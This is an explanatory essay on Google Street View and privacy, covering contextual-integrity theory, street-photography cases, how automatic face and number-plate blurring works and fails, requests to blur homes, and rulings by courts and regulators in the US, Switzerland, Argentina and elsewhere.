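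Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, expects that judges who applied contextual integrity would gradually come to favour companies. The theory gives them many values to weigh without ranking them, and it doesn't specify how to describe the setting. With Street View, a resident would describe the setting as a walk through the neighbourhood, while Google could call it mapmaking or something like journalism, and each description brings its own norms. Companies also have more money and patience than the people who sue them, and a practice that survives long enough becomes one of the norms.

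This last worry seems right, and it applies to Street View. After nineteen years, most people who live in a covered city would be surprised if their street were missing. Nissenbaum saw this problem in 1998. She recognized that if the norms are only conventions, the objection will lapse once people get used to the new practice, so she required that at least some norms protect something valuable in its own right. The clinic case passes that test, because patients still need to feel safe going to a doctor, however used they are to camera cars. Kalin-Casey's complaint about the cat passes less clearly.

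### The street photographer and the camera car

Photographers have taken pictures of strangers without asking for more than a century, and many of these pictures hang in museums. From 1999 to 2001, Philip-Lorca diCorcia photographed people walking in New York's Times Square for an exhibition called *Heads* (Goldstein, 2008, *Privacy from Photography*). One of them was Erno Nussenzweig, an Orthodox Hasidic Jew who said his religion forbade the picture. WWRN's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Orthodox Jew's Times Square Photo* reports that diCorcia took it secretly and sold ten prints for $20,000 to $30,000 each.

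Nussenzweig sued under a New York statute that restricts the use of a person's picture for advertising or trade without consent. In *Nussenzweig v. DiCorcia* (2006), Justice Judith Gische of the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial court, dismissed the case. She held that the portrait was art rather than commerce, so the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protected it. The appeal court did not decide the constitutional question. It held in *Nussenzweig v diCorcia* that the time limit for suing runs from the day a photograph is first exhibited, and that Nussenzweig had sued too late. Such a rule is hard on people who don't know that a picture of them exists, and most people in Street View don't. New York's courts did not treat everything in the street as free to use, however. In *Art, News and Privacy Expectations on the Streets of New York*, Rudell (2006) compares the case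 with another person's suit against the television company Home Box Office over being caught on camera on a New York street. A judge allowed that suit to go ahead the same year.

In one way diCorcia's picture was more intrusive. He picked Nussenzweig out of the crowd, filled the frame with his head and sold the picture. The Society Pages, a sociology site, contrasts this sort of photography, in which a person edits the world into a frame, with Google's camera, which shoots in all directions at a set interval without singling anyone out. But Gische protected diCorcia's picture because it was art, and it is hard to find artistic expression in pictures triggered by a timer or an odometer. Google needs another justification, and Fleischer's mention of journalists suggests that the public benefits from an accurate record of its streets. That is a good reason to publish pictures of the streets,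 but a weaker one for showing the faces of people who happened to be there.

Several artists have since reintroduced selection by choosing individual scenes from Street View. Rafman has collected screenshots from it since 2009, and *Nine Eyes of Google Street View* (Rafman, 2009) compares them to "photographs that no one took and memories that no one has". *The Nine Eyes of Google Street View* (Proulx, 2013) describes him wandering through the images for hours in search of scenes that "deserved" a photograph. Michael Wolf used a camera to photograph accidents and mishaps he found in Street View on his computer screen. His series won an honourable mention in the 2011 World Press Photo contest, which started an argument about whether the work was photojournalism. Doug Rickard used much the same method on run-down streets across the United States for *A New American Picture*, and the Museum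 of Modern Art in New York showed some of the pictures in 2011.

The car singles nobody out, but these works show that anyone with enough time can pick people out of its pictures afterwards. The pictures make good art partly because nobody in them was posing. Artists can also defeat a removal request without meaning to. According to MIT Docubase, a catalogue of documentary projects, Rafman looks for odd details before Google removes or blurs them.

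### What the pictures are good for

The most serious reply to the critics is that restricting street photography could limit free expression, and some of the critics made this point themselves. Ozer wrote that Street View brought two civil liberties into conflict, privacy and the right to take photographs in public places, which had been under attack since September 2001. A law broad enough to stop Google's cars might also stop a bystander from filming the police. This is a reason to limit what a company publishes and keeps, rather than who may photograph a street.

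Blurring faces may be justified, but it also makes Street View less valuable as a public record. Much of the appeal of the 1906 film of Market Street comes from the people crossing in front of the trolley. A historian who opens the Street View archive in a hundred years will find clear pictures of shopfronts, but people whose faces are blurred.

Many practical uses of street-level imagery require a view of kerbs, doors, signs or trees, but not of recognisable pedestrians. A driver can look at a junction before reaching it, a wheelchair user can check whether a restaurant has a step at the door, and a planner can count street trees without leaving the office. Volunteers for Project Sidewalk, at the University of Washington, use the imagery to mark missing kerb ramps and blocked pavements. Blurring faces doesn't interfere with these uses, so publishing them unblurred, as Google did in 2007,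 was hard to justify. Blurring houses can interfere, because the step a wheelchair user wants to see may belong to somebody who wants the house off the map.

### What perfect blurring would leave

Suppose software hid every face and number plate, which real software does not. Strangers could no longer recognise a woman photographed at a clinic, and most of the embarrassment seen on blogs in 2007 would be avoided. Her sister might still recognise her by her coat, but blurring her whole body would prevent that too, and the map would be almost as useful.

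Blurring faces would not resolve the objections about homes. Kalin-Casey's picture had no face to blur, only a cat, a window and an address, and the address is what the service exists to provide. People would still get no notice, and Google would still hold the raw imagery for as long as it keeps it, since blurring changes only what the public receives. On Nissenbaum's account, the flow of information from the street to Google needs its own justification, separate from the one for publication. Google's comparison with a passer-by doesn't supply one, because a passer-by doesn't keep files of what they see.

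Some harms fall on people who aren't in the picture. A women's shelter depends on outsiders not knowing which building it is, so a photograph of the right door could endanger everyone inside, even with every face blurred. Google consulted shelters before the launch for this reason. Patients may avoid a clinic because they have heard about the camera car, even if it never photographed them. In 2009 a newspaper columnist in Saskatoon, Canada, complained that the cars had come at the end of a long winter, before anything was green, and would make the city look bad. This may seem minor next to the danger to a shelter, but no individual resident could bring it as a privacy complaint. The same complaint applies more seriously to Rickard's photographs, because the residents of poor streets had no say in how a museum audience would see them.

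Communities also differ in their power to refuse. North Oaks, a well-off Minnesota suburb whose residents own the roads, told Google to remove its pictures of the area, and Google did. Neighbourhoods on public roads have no right to demand this.

Blurring also can't prevent judgements about whole areas. Nissenbaum describes how data brokers invent categories such as "Rural everlasting", for older, less educated people with little money who live in the country. Anyone who fits the category is treated accordingly, even if the broker never looked at them individually. Researchers now train models to score how safe or wealthy a street looks in street-level imagery, without needing any faces. If a lender or an insurer relied on such a score, a resident who had her own house blurred could still be judged by her neighbours' houses.

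## How does automatic blurring work, and what does it leave exposed?

Google ran Street View for almost a year without hiding faces automatically. In May 2008 it tested blurring software on its pictures of Manhattan, after a year of development, according to The Register's *Google trials Street View face-blurring tech* (2008). The previous October, Fleischer (2007) had described combining blurring with lower resolution to avoid showing identifiable faces. Lower resolution applies to every face without a detector, but it also makes street names and house numbers harder to read, and Google soon wanted to read both for its maps.

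### Finding the faces

*Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) describes the system Google built. It starts with a sliding-window detector, a program that scores how much one small rectangle of the picture resembles a face, then moves a few pixels along and scores the next, until it has covered the whole picture. It repeats the search at other sizes because a face across the road takes up far fewer pixels than one beside the car. Any rectangle that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. Frome and colleagues tuned the detector to catch as many faces as possible, even though it then also marked many things that weren't faces.

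A fast second program discards the detections that look false, using facts about street scenes that the detector lacks. For instance, software could use the camera's height and the distance to a wall to calculate how large a face at that spot should appear, and reject a supposed face as big as a door. The software then blurs whatever is left. A typical blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which smooths away the eyes and mouth. Because the second program only removes detections, any face the detector misses stays visible, so it made sense to accept many false alarms at the start.

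In test pictures sampled from Street View, the system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94 to 96% of number plates, leaving up to one face in nine exposed. Plates are probably easier to blur because they are flat, rectangular and much alike, while people turn their heads and stand behind things. In September 2009 Google told Switzerland's federal data protection commissioner (EDÖB, 2009) that it could not improve the software enough to blur every face and plate reliably. It also refused to have staff correct the pictures by hand because it considered the effort disproportionate. Switzerland's highest court later tolerated an error rate of about 1%.

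The 2009 figures are old, and Google doesn't appear to have published newer ones for its own software, though other developers have for theirs. Mapillary's *Protecting Privacy in the World of Better Maps* (2019) gives the company's error rate as one in 1,000 "identifiable" faces and plates, a figure that depends on which faces the company considers identifiable. The post also rates Mapillary's accuracy as on par with Google's, but acknowledges that the two companies used different test pictures.

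Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, tested several freely available tools on the same 300 frames from cameras on a car and on a small vehicle in a bicycle lane. They marked 349 faces and 610 plates by hand, and counted each as protected only if the blur covered at least 80% of it. Their own system protected 97.1% of the faces and 93.4% of the plates. Another tool, UrbanAnonymizer, protected 93.7% of the faces and 73.0% of the plates. It did worst on plates smaller than 16 pixels, protecting only 27% of them. The best current tools therefore make far fewer mistakes than Google's did in 2009, though results on different pictures aren't strictly comparable. A developer who picks a tool without testing it may still do worse than Google did then.

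### What a higher recall costs

Engineers measure a detector's errors by its recall, the share of real faces it finds, and its precision, the share of its detections that are real faces. Lowering the threshold raises recall, because the detector accepts less obvious faces, but usually lowers precision, because it also mistakes more objects such as hubcaps and shop signs for faces.

Buettner and colleagues tested EgoBlur, a tool made for footage from head-worn cameras, and found a trade-off between missing faces and blurring other things by mistake. At its default threshold of 0.9, EgoBlur protected 149 of the 349 faces and blurred only three things by mistake, a recall of 43% and a precision of 98%. At a threshold of 0.5, it protected 209 faces but made 148 mistakes, so recall rose to 60% and precision fell to 59%.

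The next table applies the same arithmetic to a million faces. The precision figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the number of false blurs can grow as precision falls. If half of all detections are real, for example, there is one false blur for every correct one.

| Recall | Faces left visible | Assumed precision | Things wrongly blurred | False blurs for each additional face hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
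| 89% | 110,000 | 90% | about 99,000 | – |
| 99% | 10,000 | 50% | 990,000 | about 9 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10% | about 9 million | about 890 |

The last row is plausible. Buettner and colleagues' system normally doesn't blur faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels. They ran it without that limit on PP4AV, a public collection of 3,203 driving pictures. It protected 37 more faces but produced 28,199 more false blurs, or about 760 for each additional face. They consider such small faces unidentifiable, though they warn that machines or people who know the person might still recognize them.

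A better detector can protect more faces and make fewer false blurs. On the researchers' own pictures, their system protected slightly more faces than a tool called deface and made 149 false blurs to deface's 414. Their system uses a general-purpose model that finds whatever a text prompt names, such as "face" or "license plate", and zooms in on each vehicle to look for small plates and for people behind the windows. Another model estimates the position of each person's body in three dimensions so that the software can avoid blurring the backs of heads. The process takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. At that speed, one card would need about 27,000 years to process Google's 280 billion images.

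Most developers prefer false blurs to missed faces. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) trained a plate detector to 93% precision and 94% recall, then set its threshold at 0.05 to catch as many plates as possible. Buettner and colleagues give the usual reason for this preference, that publishing a face can't be undone, while a false blur only hides a few pixels.

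Automatic blurring may also hide details that mapmakers need. In a discussion titled *Blur* on Mapillary's forum, contributors complain of blurred street-name plates and of a blurred list of flat numbers in the only photograph of that entrance. Mapillary can't undo these mistaken blurs because it has deleted the original images.

Recall per face also understates the risk to a person who appears in several pictures. A Street View car takes pictures so close together that it may photograph the same pedestrian five times. If the software misses 11% of faces and each miss is independent, the chance that it leaves her face unblurred in at least one of the five pictures is 44%. In practice, misses tend to be correlated, because whatever hides a face from the detector in one picture, such as a hat, is usually still there in the next. Her actual risk is therefore between 11% and 44%.

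### Recognising someone without a face

How well a blur hides a face also depends on its strength. Buettner and colleagues tested theirs with ArcFace, a face-recognition model that turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person should get similar lists. They gave ArcFace the blurred faces and a gallery of the original photographs, and counted how often it picked the right original. With a light blur, it matched 50% of 225 faces from their own recordings and 57% of 1,136 faces from PP4AV. With their normal, much heavier blur, it matched 4.0% and 3.3%. The software had failed to blur 20 of the 37 PP4AV faces that ArcFace still matched.

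This test gives the attacker the original, unblurred photograph, which a company with the raw imagery would have but a stranger wouldn't. In a second test, the attacker had only a picture taken five frames later, and ArcFace matched 2.5% of the blurred faces. Even without blurring it matched only 18.6%, so the faces were mostly too small for this test to show much about blurring.

Buettner and colleagues didn't test software that is trained on blurred images or that uses the rest of the picture. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov had tried the first approach in 2016. They trained neural networks on obscured photographs of known people, and the networks could then identify the same people in other obscured photographs without restoring the faces. The same year, Oh and colleagues studied recognition from the rest of the body in photographs from social media. They gave their system a few labelled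 pictures of each person and had it name people whose heads they had hidden. Those few pictures were enough to put a person's privacy at risk. The task was easier when the pictures came from the same event, since people were usually wearing the same clothes.

Both methods need labelled pictures and a list of candidates. Hardly anyone has such a list for a pedestrian in the middle of a large city, so a good blur protects her fairly well from strangers. Near her home, the location itself suggests who she might be, and a neighbour can recognise her coat or her dog without software. Street View displays only the month and year, but somebody who remembers the camera car coming past knows the day, which also helps to identify her.

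Fleischer argued in 2007 that a person whose face can't be identified is not an "identifiable" person in privacy law. But in his case against Google, Switzerland's commissioner argued that people photographed close to where they live could be identified even with their faces obscured, according to the judgment of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The commissioner seems right that they could be identified in practice, whether or not they count as "identifiable" in law.

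Google's promises about blurring have become more cautious. In an older version of its imagery policy, Google assured readers that a blurred person or vehicle could not be identified. In the current version, it says only that its technology is "designed to blur" identifiable faces and plates. Google also offers to blur a person's whole body on request, but few people will ask, since they would first have to find themselves in the archive. It removes whole bodies from pictures before using them to prompt generative AI. The automatic blurring described in the policy applies to Google's own pictures, while panoramas that users upload come under separate rules.

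### The unblurred originals

For years Google also kept the original, unblurred pictures. *Google Street View*, a legal opinion for the parliament of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, describes how the company photographed streets and sent the pictures to the United States for storage with passers-by still recognisable.

In 2010 European regulators asked Google to cut how long it kept unblurred images from a year to six months. Google answered that it needed the originals to keep its maps accurate, correct blurring mistakes and build better map products. Correcting mistakes is a good reason, and Mapillary once kept its own unblurred copies for the same purpose. Building better products is a much weaker reason, because it would justify keeping the images for any purpose the company later thought of. Neither reason obviously requires keeping them for a full year.

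In Germany, Google agreed in 2009 to make people, cars and houses unrecognisable in the raw imagery too, if those affected asked. *Information zur Umsetzung des Vorab-Widerspruchs*, a leaflet from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), told residents that an objection to a picture of their house also covered the raw data. This helped householders, who knew where the camera would go, but did little for pedestrians, who would have had to know that Google had photographed them.

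Other developers keep clear pictures for similar reasons. *BMD-45* (2026), a collection of traffic-camera images for training vehicle detectors, contains blurred faces and plates. Volunteers labelled the images before the blurring so that they could accurately mark small vehicles and tell similar types apart. They could therefore see faces and plates that are hidden from the public.

### What blurring does to a model

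Blurring faces makes pictures somewhat less useful for computer vision. Buettner and colleagues ran a trained model that locates people's joints and facial features on the original and blurred versions of the same pictures. They then scored how well the two sets of results agreed, with 100% meaning that blurring made no difference. The score was 54% on their own recordings and 40% on the PP4AV dataset. For points on the head alone, it was 22% and 12%. This could be a problem for self-driving cars, because it matters whether a pedestrian at the kerb is looking at the traffic.

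The researchers then used an image generator to replace each blur with an invented face looking in the same direction as the real one. The scores rose to 80% and 68%. ArcFace matched the invented faces to the originals about 6% of the time, slightly more often than it matched the blurred ones. Invented faces also have a drawback in a public record of a street, because they show people who were never there.

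Those results come from a model that had already finished training. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) instead trained models on anonymised pictures to detect people and estimate their poses. In their tests, ordinary methods such as blurring noticeably reduced accuracy, especially when they hid the whole body, while replacing faces with realistic artificial ones reduced it very little. Blurred faces should hardly affect a model that counts trees or classifies buildings, but false blurs would matter more to one that reads shop signs.

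### Blurring a house on request

Google blurs faces and license plates automatically, but it blurs a house only if the owner or a tenant requests it. Google's *Blur Street View Imagery* explains how. The requester finds the home in Google Maps, opens the Street View picture, clicks "Report a Problem" and selects "My home". She then certifies that she has the authority to ask, enters the address and uploads proof, such as a lease, or a utility bill no more than six months old. She should black out her name and account numbers. Google deletes the document after 60 days.

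In 2007 Google asked Kevin Bankston for a copy of his photo ID. It now tells people requesting a blur not to send any government ID. In April 2026 it required proof of address only in the United States. WinFuture's *Google Street View* (2026) reports that Google extended the rule to Germany on 28 July to stop prank requests. Before that, German homeowners could do nothing if somebody else had their house blurred.

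Blurring is permanent because Google deletes the unblurred originals, according to *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (2026), by the data protection commissioner of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. This protects the resident who asked for the blur, since Google no longer has a clear picture to lose, sell or reuse. But the next owner may want buyers to see the house. The Daily Dot quotes a Reddit user who said they asked Google to blur only a security camera, and that Google blurred the whole house and would not reverse it.

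The Daily Dot quotes Google's policy that a blurred home will be hidden in "all historical and future images". But when Google published new pictures of Germany, earlier objections lapsed and residents had to object again, according to a German press release, *Google Street View* (2024). Google's blur also doesn't affect pictures of the house in other companies' services.

Residents can have good reasons to ask Google to blur their homes. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) explains in its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* why Google must blur house fronts in Street View on request but need not do so in the 3D aerial views of Google Earth. Street View cameras photograph homes from close by, so they can show the condition of the house, the make of the car in the drive and sometimes the inside of a room. Aerial views may reveal a pool or a conservatory, but not how the residents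 live.

But a blur also draws attention to the house. When every other building on the street is sharp, viewers can see that somebody there wanted to hide something, and the address stays on the map. In September 2026 this happened to Garrett Langley, chief executive of Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates and record where and when each car passed. After he argued on Fox News that people who care only about privacy or only about safety have the wrong priorities, critics noticed that what they took to be his house was blurred on Street View. Users then reportedly labelled the property a public toilet on Google Maps.

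The headline of Okunytė's *Flock Safety CEO backlash turns personal over privacy* (2026) says Langley hid his home himself. Tech Times UK's *Flock Safety CEO's Home Marked 'Public Toilet' After It Was Blurred* (2026) is more careful, reporting that nobody has established who requested the blur and that the toilet listing is unverified. Either way, the blur gave Langley's critics a picture to share, though it would also have kept a burglar from studying the windows. A resident whom nobody is looking for is probably better off with the blur, since she runs little risk of this kind of attention. If someone's address is already circulating online, the blur may draw more attention than the house itself.

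## What have courts and regulators required?

Google blurs homes and bodies when people ask, and in some countries the law requires it to. People's legal rights depend mainly on where the car drove. In the United States, a person who objects to her picture has to show that taking or publishing it was a wrong the courts already recognise, while in most of Europe the company has to show that it has a good enough reason to hold the picture.

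### Two legal starting points

American privacy claims rest mainly on torts, civil wrongs that a person can sue over. Judge Jordan's opinion in *Aaron Boring, et al v. Google Inc* (2010) lists the four privacy torts that Pennsylvania recognises. Most other states recognise some or all of them, but none of the four fits an ordinary street picture well.

| Tort | What the claimant has to show | Why a street picture seldom qualifies |
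|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | A deliberate intrusion into private matters that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | Somebody walking down a street is not in seclusion |
| Publicity given to private life | Publication of private facts that is highly offensive and of no legitimate concern to the public | A view from the road is rarely a private fact |
| Appropriation of name or likeness | Use of the claimant's name or likeness for the user's own benefit | Google doesn't use any particular passer-by to promote the service |
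| False light | Publicity that gives a false and offensive impression of the claimant | Google adds no captions, so any false impression comes from viewers |

The Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, states that photographing somebody on a public highway is not an intrusion. It makes an exception for things people keep hidden even in public, such as their underwear. That exception might have covered the woman whose underwear showed on Street View in 2007, but she would also have had to prove that the intrusion was deliberate, which is difficult when a camera takes a picture every few feet.

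The law in much of Europe starts from a personality right, a person's right to have others respect their body, honour, name, private life and image. People can enforce it against companies and neighbours as well as the state. In *1C_230/2011* (2012), its judgment on Street View, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court (the Bundesgericht) divided the right to one's own image into two parts. People may resist targeted photography meant to identify them or pry into their lives, and they may decide whether others publish their picture. The court's examples of private moments in public include a goodbye kiss in the street.

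Data protection law also applies, even if the picture embarrasses nobody. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data. Companies that run camera cars can't get consent from everybody on the pavement, so they generally rely on legitimate interest instead. The company must have a lawful and genuine interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Those people can object later, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

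Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must also state a specific purpose when it collects personal data, and it may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would have expected when it collected the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people. Scientific and statistical research generally counts as compatible if the researchers take precautions. Regulators have since issued guidance on the separate question of whether training AI models on street pictures is compatible.

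Several Latin American countries follow the European pattern. Argentina's civil code requires consent for taking or reproducing a person's image, with exceptions that include public events and news. It also holds people liable for damages if they arbitrarily interfere in another person's life, for instance by publishing their portrait.

### Photographs from a private driveway

Aaron and Christine Boring lived on a private road in Pittsburgh with a sign that, they said, read "Private Road, No Trespassing". A Google car photographed their house and swimming pool from their driveway, and they found the pictures on Street View. In April 2008 they sued for invasion of privacy, trespass and other wrongs, asking for more than $25,000 on each claim plus punitive damages. A federal trial court dismissed the case in February 2009, before hearing any evidence. The Third Circuit appeals court therefore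 had to assume that the Borings' account was true and decide whether it would entitle them to any legal remedy.

The court rejected the Borings' privacy claims. Jordan wrote that no person of ordinary sensibilities would suffer shame or humiliation because a vehicle entered an ungated driveway and photographed the view. Under the Restatement, knocking on a stranger's front door isn't highly offensive, and he thought a passing car was arguably less intrusive. A visitor or delivery man would have seen the same house, garage and pool, and the Borings did not claim that the camera had caught them indoors. Jordan recognised that they were really complaining about the photograph, not the car's brief presence, but held that the picture's existence was not highly offensive either. The claim about publicity failed for the same reason.

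The court found neither a delivery man's glance nor a published picture offensive, but gave no other reason for treating them the same. The case would have been a better test of whether they differ if the pictures had shown Mrs Boring in the pool. They showed only buildings and the pool, and Google said that a similar view of the house had once been on the county assessor's website.

The trespass claim survived. In Pennsylvania, anyone who deliberately enters another person's land without permission commits a trespass, even if they do no harm, so the trial court was wrong to expect proof of damage. Jordan warned that the Borings might "collect one dollar and whatever sense of vindication that may bring". On 2 December 2010 the trial court approved an agreement in which Google admitted the trespass, according to the property news service Inman (2010), and Harvard Law School's *Google trespass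 on private road to photograph home garners $1 in damages* confirms that the Borings received one dollar.

The Harvard note contrasts the case with *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, in which a Wisconsin court allowed $100,000 for a trespass in 1997. The defendant had dragged a mobile home across a couple's field after they had expressly refused permission. The Borings had only put up a sign, and the Third Circuit saw nothing outrageous in a single short visit. Harmless trespasses can therefore lead to large damages in America if they are wilful enough, but a camera car that takes a wrong turn risks very little. A trespass claim also concerns only the driving, so if Google had taken the same pictures from a public road with a longer pole, the Borings would have had no claim left. The Third Circuit's opinion is non-precedential, so later courts don't have to follow it.

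### Switzerland's conditions

The Swiss case was broader, because the federal data protection commissioner brought it on behalf of everyone in the pictures. Google opened Street View in Switzerland in August 2009. The commissioner found that Google's software had left many faces and number plates visible, recommended changes that September, and sued when Google rejected most of them. In March 2011 the Federal Administrative Court ordered Google to make every face and plate unrecognisable before publication, by hand if necessary. Google appealed, arguing that this amounted to a ban. The Federal Supreme Court decided the appeal on 31 May 2012. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data protection site, the decision is in the court's official collection of leading cases.

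Google first argued that the pictures weren't personal data. The court ruled that the raw imagery was, as were published pictures in which somebody remained recognisable, number plates, houses and gardens, because an interested person could easily link any of these to somebody. It didn't decide whether a plain house front with no view indoors is personal data, since the commissioner hadn't asked for house fronts to be hidden. German authorities did ask for this, with quite different results.

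Google then argued that people in the street were only background to the picture. The court answered that any user can zoom in until a passer-by fills the screen, whatever Google intended. Unlike the Third Circuit, it also rejected the argument that passers-by see the same things anyway. It held that even if people walking past can see into a garden, noticing it for a moment is different from photographing it and publishing the picture permanently.

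The court also found that Google had violated purpose limitation and the related duty of transparency. People could see the cars, but they couldn't tell whether a car was recording, or that its purpose was to put pictures of the whole street online. A notice on the internet a week beforehand wasn't enough to fix this.

After so many findings against Google, the court might have been expected to uphold the order. It changed the order instead, because of how it weighed the interests on each side. The lower court had counted only Google's commercial interest. The Supreme Court added the interest of the people who use Street View to plan a journey or look for a flat. It also noted that most of the pictures reveal little about anybody, are some time old, and carry no exact date. On that basis it accepted that the software could miss about 1%, as long as Google met these conditions:

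- Google must keep its blurring software up to date and aim to hide everything.
- It must correct any remaining mistake quickly and free of charge when somebody reports it, without asking them to justify the request. The link has to be easy to see, and people who prefer to write must have a postal address in Switzerland.
- Near women's shelters, old people's homes, prisons, schools, courts and hospitals, it must hide more than faces before it publishes the picture. Skin colour, clothing and aids such as wheelchairs must be unrecognisable too.
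- It must not publish views into enclosed gardens and yards that an ordinary passer-by couldn't see and that a camera more than two metres up recorded, unless the people concerned agree. It had up to three years to remove existing ones.
- It must announce new drives and new pictures in the media, including the local press, and repeat the information about how to object at least every three years.

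Google's cameras stood about 2.8 metres above the road, and the company argued that bus and tram passengers and people in neighbouring buildings had the same view. The court replied that a still picture with a zoom gives far more people a far more precise view than anyone gets from a bus. It set the height limit at two metres because the road usually lies a little below the pavement, so a camera at that height sees roughly what a pedestrian sees, and a hedge blocks the view of both.

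The 1% error rate the court accepted is only approximate. The lower court had put the rate at 0.9 to 2.5%, whereas Google's engineers had reported in 2009 that the software missed about one face in nine. The Swiss figures may be lower because they count pictures, many of which contain no faces, or because the software had improved since 2009. The court itself counted pictures. The commissioner estimated that Google had published 20 million of them in Switzerland, so an error rate of 2% would leave 400,000 inadequately blurred, and a rate of 1% would leave 200,000.

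The clinic rule is probably the most useful part of the judgment. It accounts for what a location reveals about the people pictured there, and it applies before publication, so patients don't have to find their own images first. The court said that if hiding each person proved too difficult, Google could blur the whole building and everyone around it, provided the blur didn't show who had asked for it or why.

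### A naked man behind a two-metre wall

In 2017 a Google car drove through Bragado, a town west of Buenos Aires, and photographed a policeman from behind as he stood naked in his yard, which had a wall about two metres high. The picture showed his house number and street name. Argentine television broadcast it, and his colleagues and neighbours recognised him. He sued Google and two media companies.

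The first judge dismissed the claim in 2024. Diario Judicial's *Una sentencia al desnudo* (2024) quotes his reason, that the claimant himself was the first to break the rules of neighbourliness, morality and decency. This reasoning treats being naked at home as a kind of consent to whatever follows.

The appeal judges reversed the decision in July 2025. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Google ordered to pay Argentine pictured naked in garden* (2025), they reasoned that the camera had captured the man inside his home's boundaries, not in a public space, and that the wall, which Google had argued was not high enough, was taller than an average person. They said Google's practice of blurring faces and number plates showed that it knew it had a duty to avoid harming people, but that here it had exposed a whole naked body. Observacom's *Argentinian court finds Google guilty of violating man's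 privacy* reports that they also considered photographing towns on a large scale inherently risky, so Google is liable for the harm even though the activity is legal. The judges gave Google ten days to remove the picture.

Reports differ on how much Google must pay. The Buenos Aires Times, which carried a report from the news agency AFP, and Fox Business' *Court rules Google must pay $12,500 to man photographed naked* both give about US$12,500. Observacom gives three million pesos, or about $2,400. The difference may be interest, which Argentine courts usually add from the date of the harm and which would be substantial over eight years.

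Google's point about the wall is true only because its camera is mounted on a pole. Suppose a camera at the Swiss height of 2.8 metres passes five metres from a two-metre wall. Its line of sight over the wall drops 80 centimetres every five metres, so ten metres behind the wall it can see everything more than 40 centimetres above the ground, which is nearly all of a standing man. If the camera were at two metres, its line of sight would be level, and it could see the man only if he were taller than the wall. A homeowner would therefore need a much higher wall to block the view from a camera car than to block the view of pedestrians.

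The judges also cleared the media companies, reasoning that their coverage had helped highlight Google's mistake. This is hard to accept, because most of the ridicule came from the broadcasts, and viewers could have learned about the mistake without seeing the man's house number.

The ruling doesn't give Argentines a general claim against Street View. *Street View Images*, a note by the law firm Marval, describes another case in which a man sued because the service showed his home, workplace and car. He said this had led to security incidents and that he had to move house and replace the car. A federal appeal court rejected the claim because the pictures showed only what anyone could see from the street, with no view indoors and no legible number plate. An expert had told the court that Google's software hides faces, plates and house numbers, though the house number was visible in the Bragado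 case.

| Case | Camera height | Walls | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boring, US, 2010 | Not discussed | The driveway had no gate, so any visitor could see the same view | Google needed it to enter the land, but not to photograph the house |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 2012 | Two metres for views into enclosed private areas | A hedge or fence that stops a pedestrian's view must also stop the camera's | Google needs it for enclosed areas; elsewhere people can object afterwards |
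| Bragado, Argentina, 2025 | No limit set | A wall taller than an average person made the yard private | The man had given none, and being naked at home didn't count as giving it |
| Home, workplace and car, Argentina | Not discussed | Nothing blocked the view from the street | Google didn't need it |

### What regulators asked for

Most of the conditions in the Swiss judgment had already come up in talks between Google and regulators elsewhere. Street View opened in Japan in August 2008, and at a meeting in Tokyo in February 2009 Google's representatives conceded that they had not considered privacy enough. They promised to notify local governments before photographing, which Google had done in other countries but not in Japan. Google also lowered its cameras there that year by 95 centimetres, to 2.05 metres. The older pictures, including those taken over residents' hedges, stayed up until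 new ones replaced them.

Three European authorities temporarily stopped the cars. Greece's stopped them in 2009 and asked for more privacy guarantees, and the government allowed the service in January 2010 on condition that it protected privacy adequately. The Czech data protection office refused permission in September 2010, after more than half a year of negotiation, because the cameras took in more than "the ordinary sight from a street". It gave permission in May 2011 when Google lowered the cameras by 30 centimetres. By the arithmetic above, lowering a camera from 2.8 to 2.5 metres would still leave a man ten metres behind a two-metre wall visible from the waist up, so the Czech change protected privacy much less than the Japanese one.

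Austria halted Street View after Google admitted that its cars had recorded data from Wi-Fi networks, a separate matter from the pictures. In April 2011 the Austrian authority let Google register Street View. Under the terms described in *Authorities in Austria and Switzerland rule on Google Street View*, Google agreed to blur faces and plates before publication and to tell the public about the right to object.

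Street View images of Greek streets appeared in June 2014, more than four years after the authorities had given permission, and images of Austrian cities appeared in July 2018, more than seven years after permission there. Regulators, who are often blamed for gaps in European coverage, caused the first delay in each country, but most of the wait followed a decision in Google's favour. Google may have found the conditions too costly, or it may have had better uses for its cars.

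In 2010, the EU's national authorities also jointly asked Google to keep unblurred images for six months instead of a year, and to warn residents online and in the local press before the cars arrived. A Google executive said that such demands might make the company reconsider whether to drive through Europe again. The Swiss court later explained that people who know the car is coming can avoid the area, and that those who don't use the internet, or don't check Google Maps every week, need to hear about it some other way. Warnings help householders less than pedestrians, because householders can move their own cars and close their curtains but can't hide their houses.

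Other regulators objected less. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner concluded that the service didn't break the law, after Google had promised to blur faces and licence plates and to wait at least three months before publishing. In Britain, the campaign group Privacy International complained in 2009, citing more than 200 reports from people who could be identified in the images. The Information Commissioner's Office declined to shut the service down, saying that would be disproportionate to the small risk to privacy.

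### Objections from governments about security

Governments have also restricted Street View to protect military sites and prevent attacks. Like privacy rules, these restrictions result in blurred or deleted images, but they protect state secrets rather than people in the street. No court publicly weighs the interests involved, and officials rarely publish their reasons. In the United States, the Borings received one dollar from their lawsuit, while the Defense Department easily got Google to remove images of its bases and stay away from them.

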